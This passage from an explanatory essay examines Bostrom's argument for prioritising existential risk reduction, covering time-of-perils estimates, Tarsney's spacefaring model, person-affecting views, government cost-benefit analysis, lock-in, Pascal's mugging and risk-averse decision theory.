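*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons for thinking the probability isn't so low. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, threaten us for as long as they exist. Others may be transitions we go through once. If superintelligent AI is impossible, or if we survive its arrival, that danger may not come back every century. The essay puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. When a commenter asked why it wasn't 0.5 or 50,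 the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement.

The essay also objects to using one fixed rate when nobody knows the true rate. Suppose someone thinks later risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent per century. They should average the two gains in the worked example, 40 and 10,000 lives, which gives an expected gain of about 5,000. If they average the risks first, they get a risk of about 10 per cent and a gain of only 90 lives. The lower-risk case accounts for nearly all the expected lives because humanity would probably last much longer in it.

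The first commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog post accepts that the reply may work but points out that it changes the argument. The original argument depended on dangerous technology and a large future. The new one also depends on a technology that, in good hands, removes the danger from all the others, so somebody who doesn't expect superintelligence has much less reason to accept it. Another commenter thinks "security in numbers", with people living around many stars, makes a stronger case, but people in the Earth-bound example don't have that protection.

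Thorstad (2025) replied on 26 December in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, complaining that supporters keep assigning convenient probabilities instead of arguing for them. The very large numbers depend on a version of the time of perils in which risk is now 10 to 20 per cent per century, plunges by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad sees no reason to give this combination a 1 per cent chance. We could make countless strong claims about the distant future, and most of them must be very improbable because they exclude one another. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever.

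The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied under a copy of the post that the time of carols is nowhere near as credible, and that Thorstad can't treat a sceptic's starting probabilities as the default. Another commenter, David Mathers, gave a better reason why the two differ in credibility, which is that people want to avoid dying and will probably keep working at it, while hardly anyone is working towards compulsory carols. The worked example also doesn't depend on the first of Thorstad's four claims, because the present level of risk cancels out and only the later risk affects the result.

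Thorstad's warning against repeating this kind of reply is more convincing, because each 1 per cent chance divides the estimate by 100. Combining a 1 per cent chance of lasting safety with a 1 per cent chance that people fill the Earth, as the demographic objection might require, reduces Bostrom's cautious hundred million lives to 10,000. Only the digital estimate would stay large after many such reductions. Whether remote chances of huge futures should decide what we do is a separate question.

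### Survival among the stars

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), tests the argument differently, by asking how low later risk must be for spending on survival to do more good than spending on health. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the effects of our actions on the far future. Tarsney chooses mostly pessimistic inputs, to make things hard for it:

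- A million dollars spent on public health in poor countries buys 10,000 years of healthy life.
- The same million spent on survival raises the chance that humanity lasts another thousand years by 2 × 10^-14. Tarsney gets this by supposing that everyone on Earth, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could improve the odds by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work.
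- After those thousand years, the Earth produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually.
- People also begin to spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they reach adds 300 million healthy years annually.

Spending on survival is then the better choice only if the later risk is below about 0.0135 per cent a year, or 1.34 per cent per century. Recalculating from the inputs gives the same threshold. Tarsney's rate also includes the chance that another intelligent species would have taken our place, but he puts this at no more than one in a million a year, so nearly all of the rate is extinction risk.

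Thorstad reruns the model with the slower settlers described earlier, and the threshold falls about tenfold, to 0.00145 per cent a year. The settled region has only 1/8,000 of the volume, but the threshold falls much less because the value of the future in this model grows roughly with the fourth power of safety, so halving the risk makes the future about sixteen times more valuable. Thorstad adds that at Tarsney's old threshold, health spending would now be five hundred times better. With Tarsney's inputs, the figure is nearly five thousand, so Thorstad understates the objection.

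Both thresholds depend heavily on the guess about how much a million dollars can reduce the risk. If it reduces the risk by 2 × 10^-14, Bostrom's cut of 10^-8 would cost $500 billion. Tarsney also cites figures from Benjamin Todd that imply a reduction of 10^-7 per million dollars, at which the same cut would cost $100,000. On Todd's figures, about seventeen years of ordinary life on Earth after the thousand years are up would be enough to justify spending the million dollars, even without interstellar travel.

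If people never leave the solar system, Tarsney's pessimistic inputs lower the threshold to about 0.0000012 per cent a year, or roughly one in a million per century. Tarsney calls this "extremely demanding", and notes that the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might exceed it even without counting the risk of catastrophes. The threshold rises to about 0.6 per cent a year if a million dollars instead buys a 10^-10 improvement and the solar system supports a hundred times as much well-being as today.

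Tarsney doesn't assume a time of perils, partly because most of the risks that worry us now were unimaginable a century ago, so later centuries may bring new ones. But the model starts a thousand years from now, when any perilous period may be over, and Tarsney thinks we shouldn't settle on a single rate for the risk after that. Suppose we give large-scale space settlement a one in a thousand chance and, if it happens, give a one in a thousand chance that the later risk is no more than one in a million a year. Spending on survival then does at least 47 times as much good as spending on health, even with the pessimistic figure for what the money buys. The two would do about equal good if the combined chance of that safe, spacefaring future were one in 47 million instead of one in a million.

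## Value assumptions and very small probabilities

In all of these sums, a future person's happy life counts as a gain, even if that person will exist only because humanity survived. Bostrom in effect assumes a simple form of the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains. Many people find this hard to accept. They want to make people happy, but they think that creating a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse.

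### Counting only the living

If creating people is neutral, extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone alive. Cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) then prevents only 80 deaths in expectation, less than a millionth of the hundred million lives that Bostrom claims. The value is even lower in his units, where a life lasts a hundred years. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so 80 deaths would take away 3,200 years, or 32 lives. Bostrom's claim about such a small cut therefore fails on this view. But a cut of one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths in expectation, which is more than the number of people who die in a year from all causes.

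Neutrality also has problems, one of which the philosopher John Broome has pressed. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better one. If creating the child is neutral either way, each outcome is exactly as good as having no child. That would make the two outcomes equally good, even though the second is better. Defenders of neutrality usually answer that we can't rank having the child against having none, so neither outcome is exactly as good as having no child.

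Many people also hold that creating a miserable person is bad, although creating a happy one isn't good. This asymmetry seems to favour extinction, since any long future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones can't make up for them. Mogensen argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children.

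A government can justify a good deal of spending without settling any of this. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and work out from published estimates that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together pose a risk of about 1.85 per cent over a decade. They then propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. It would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade, and they expect it to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

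- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

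About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pay for itself even if nobody else counted. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the cost. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. They defend it by imagining all the ways the decade might go and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the package lowered the risk by only 0.06 points, the benefits in the cautious version of the calculation would no longer cover the cost.

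On the cautious figures, a cut of 10^-8 in the risk of 5 billion deaths (which humanity might survive) is worth about $6.5 million to the United States, and the package achieves it at a cost of about $4 million. If the same cut were worth a hundred million lives at $7 million each, it would justify spending $700 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley therefore say that the argument from future lives "overshoots". A government that acted on it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove that government. They argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much. The main exception is refuges that would help civilisation recover but do little for people alive now. They think governments should fund these only as far as present citizens are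 willing to pay.

In a 2026 paper on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), Bostrom himself calculated what follows if only existing people count. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, an immediate launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If medicine could add only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

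Bostrom then considers delaying superintelligence while safety research lowers the risk. In most cases the best delay is less than ten years, because people keep dying in the meantime. In his 2003 paper, by contrast, cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For existing people, the same cut prevents 80 million deaths in expectation. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, the cut is worth a delay of about 15 months.

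The two papers don't contradict each other, because they count different people. Bostrom says he set the impersonal analysis aside for later work and that an all-things-considered answer would have to include other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

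### Whether survival is good, and how good

On the total view, the value of reducing extinction risk also depends on how good future lives would be. If the average future life were bad, Bostrom's product would be negative, because the reduction in risk would still add a hundred million expected lives, but adding them would make the outcome worse. The product is also smaller if the future could be either good or bad. For example, if humanity, once saved from extinction, has a 90 per cent chance of a good future and a 10 per cent chance of one that is equally large and equally bad, the reduction is worth 80 million good lives. If the two futures are equally likely, its expected value is zero.

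Bostrom's definition of existential risk gives him a partial answer. It includes the permanent loss of our potential for desirable development, so a future of lasting misery counts as an existential catastrophe, and reducing existential risk makes such a future less likely too. Whether the value is positive or negative is a much greater worry for work that only prevents extinction, since that work may make miserable futures more likely.

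The definition doesn't help with futures that are good but could have been better. MacAskill and Assadi discuss these in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine that small terrorist groups can build weapons able to kill everyone, and that governments could respond by forming a strong world government. This would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian habits would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable forever. If a full-value future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Maxipok still recommends the world government, because it ranks options only by the probability of catastrophe.

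Bostrom's calculation also gives small improvements to the future a large value. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, making the future that follows survival better by one part in a hundred million is worth 80 million lives (0.8 × 10^16 × 10^-8). That is nearly as much as the reduction in risk he considers, so the size of the future can't by itself show that preventing catastrophe should come first.

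Maxipok would escape this objection if nearly every likely future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and nothing we did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories". He has also suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would improve over time until they were nearly as good as possible.

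Forethought's paper gives two reasons for doubting this. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. And if groups with different values divided space, some might use their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

These differences matter for the far future only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi think they could last, and that civilisation is at least as likely to become locked into a lasting arrangement this century as to go extinct. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, keeping backup copies of themselves to check that their goals hadn't drifted. Settlers might also be able to defend distant stars against much stronger attackers, in which case whoever arrived first could stay permanently. A law that required governments to renew their early decisions about space or digital minds might therefore improve the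 whole future, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so an example like the world government doesn't refute it if such cases are rare. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stricter principle, on which any action that is nearly the best overall in the most important decisions must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. The two sides also disagree less than the example suggests, because a dictatorship that wasted most of the future would already count as an existential catastrophe. They disagree about losses too small to be "drastic", such as the 5 per cent in the example. But a rule of thumb can't support Bostrom's ranking of existential risk reduction strictly above every other global public good.

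### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's second calculation, lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by 10^-20 outweighs saving a billion lives. Anyone who reasons like this seems easy to exploit, and Bostrom himself wrote the best-known illustration, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In it, a mugger tries to argue Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising to magically give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. If Pascal thinks there is even a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger will do so, the expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16, or 100 happy days. That is more than the wallet is worth to him, so he hands it over. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* updates the story with a mugger who cites research on existential risk.

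Pascal's trouble comes from fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worth giving up for a chance of a large enough good, however small the chance. Bostrom set aside this problem with extremely small chances in the 2013 article.

The cautious calculation resembles Pascal's mugging much less than the bold one does. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks. A 10^-8 cut in existential risk is a hundred times smaller, but a million people who each achieved it would together lower the risk by a full percentage point. It would take 10^18 cuts of 10^-20 to do the same, or more than a hundred million for every person alive.

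In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of Monton's examples is the St Petersburg game, in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value should pay any price to play, and would almost certainly end up poor.

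This approach, known as Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, needs a probability threshold, and any threshold causes problems. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that under this rule one person could be required to avoid a project while a group of a hundred should go ahead, because the group's combined chance of success is about a hundred times higher. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, add that the answer depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years seems far too likely to ignore, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. A person who ignored every one of them would see no value in the offer.

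A rule of ignoring very small probabilities might not block Bostrom's cautious calculation. If the risk is 20 per cent, cutting it by one millionth of a percentage point raises the chance of a long future from 80 per cent to 80.000001 per cent. Neither figure is small enough to ignore, but the chance that the cut makes the difference is tiny. Someone who ignores chances of that kind will reject the calculation, but may also have to ignore the chance that their own vote decides an election. The rule works better against the attempt to rescue the Earth-bound estimate with a credence of 10^-16 in space settlement, because at that credence settlement itself is almost certain not to happen.

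Beckstead and Thomas show why the problem of very small probabilities has no easy solution. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

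To avoid this, you have to refuse at least one of the trades, passing up an enormous gain because of a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timid", and they call accepting the whole series "reckless", which is nearly the same as fanatical. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

The most natural reason for refusing a trade is that value has an upper limit, so beyond some point more happy years add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of our actions would then depend on events we can't affect. If distant galaxies already contained enough happiness to bring the universe near the limit, ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter.

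MacAskill and Assadi raise a different problem, that badness doesn't seem to have a limit, since twice as much torture seems about twice as bad. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system comes close to the upper limit on goodness, filling all of them with suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as that system is good. A probability of this above one in 10^22 would then make survival bad in expectation, so limiting the value of good futures lets tiny chances of terrible ones outweigh them.

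Recklessness is a particular problem for defenders of Bostrom's argument. Reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite good above any finite good, so even a tiny chance of an eternal paradise would outrank 10^52 lives. Someone who relies on fanaticism to prioritize existential risk may therefore have to give religious aims higher priority.

### Risk aversion and extinction

Expected value also leaves no room for caution. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, keeps the total view but uses a decision theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets a cautious person give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Pettigrew imagines a donor who can support either a Happy Future Fund or a Quiet End Foundation. The fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred thousand, and the foundation, which works for a painless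 end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. (The paper says one in ten thousand in words, but its formulas use the smaller figure.)

The table gives Pettigrew's four futures before any donation. The last column applies moderate risk aversion, that of someone who would rather have 36 units of some good for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing.

| Future | Value in very happy years of life | Probability | Weight for the cautious donor |
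|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-8 |
| Middling | 10^11 | 0.99 | 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-7 |

By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is easily the best choice and adds about a billion very happy years. But for the cautious donor, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Both futures become more likely if humanity survives, so the Quiet End Foundation is that donor's best choice. Pettigrew doesn't say whether we should accept this conclusion or treat it as a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong.

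At this degree of risk aversion, the result reverses if the miserable future is only a third as likely as Pettigrew supposes. It also depends on a miserable future being possible. If survival could only be good, as in Bostrom's calculation, and the risk of extinction were 20 per cent, the same cautious donor would value a small cut in that risk at about a third more than its expected value.

Pettigrew goes further and argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously when their choices affect others. His example is a mountain guide who can't consult the other climbers on the rope and knows that some of them would rather turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, accept that many people will think the guide should turn back, but doubt that this shows cautious attitudes deserve extra weight. They argue that a duty not to expose people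 to serious harm without their consent would explain the intuition more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. By contrast, nobody minds if you give a friend a raffle ticket instead of cash of equal value, even though the friend may dislike risk. They add that our choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be, so we can't simply find out future people's attitudes and follow them.

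Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply to the extinction argument itself is more practical. A donor who fears a long miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Turning a miserable future into a middling or happy one is better than turning it into extinction, however cautious the donor is. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or engineered disease, might also leave survivors in the misery the donor wants to prevent. They argue that a painless end isn't available, but they don't claim to show that it would be worse if it were.

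### The public critics

Critics outside this kind of academic philosophy have also objected to the calculation, including the philosophers Émile Torres and Alice Crary and the science writer Adam Becker, in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. They mainly worry that multiplying invented probabilities by the value of a large enough future can justify almost anything, and that the claims of people suffering now would count for almost nothing as a result.

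Both parts of this worry have a basis in the article. Bostrom himself compares the tiniest cut in existential risk to a billion lives. He gives no evidence that anyone could cut the risk by 10^-20, or could tell whether they had. If one person claims that a project lowers the risk by that much, another can claim that it raises the risk by the same amount, and no observation will show who is right.

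But the article doesn't say that anyone may harm living people to get such a reduction in risk. The critics infer this, which requires the further premise that we may do whatever has the highest expected value. Bostrom doesn't assert that premise, and he says there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. The critics can fairly answer that people who quote the numbers often leave out the qualifications, and that neglecting living people can do great harm even if nobody attacks them.

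The best reply is to argue for work on existential risk without relying on very small probabilities. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers the risk by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, a hundred thousand times Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8, and most of its benefits go to people who are already alive. Critics can dispute that estimate by examining the vaccines, monitoring and research it depends on. This reply doesn't justify asking living people to give up more than the protection is worth to them, and the critics' objection still applies to arguments for doing so.
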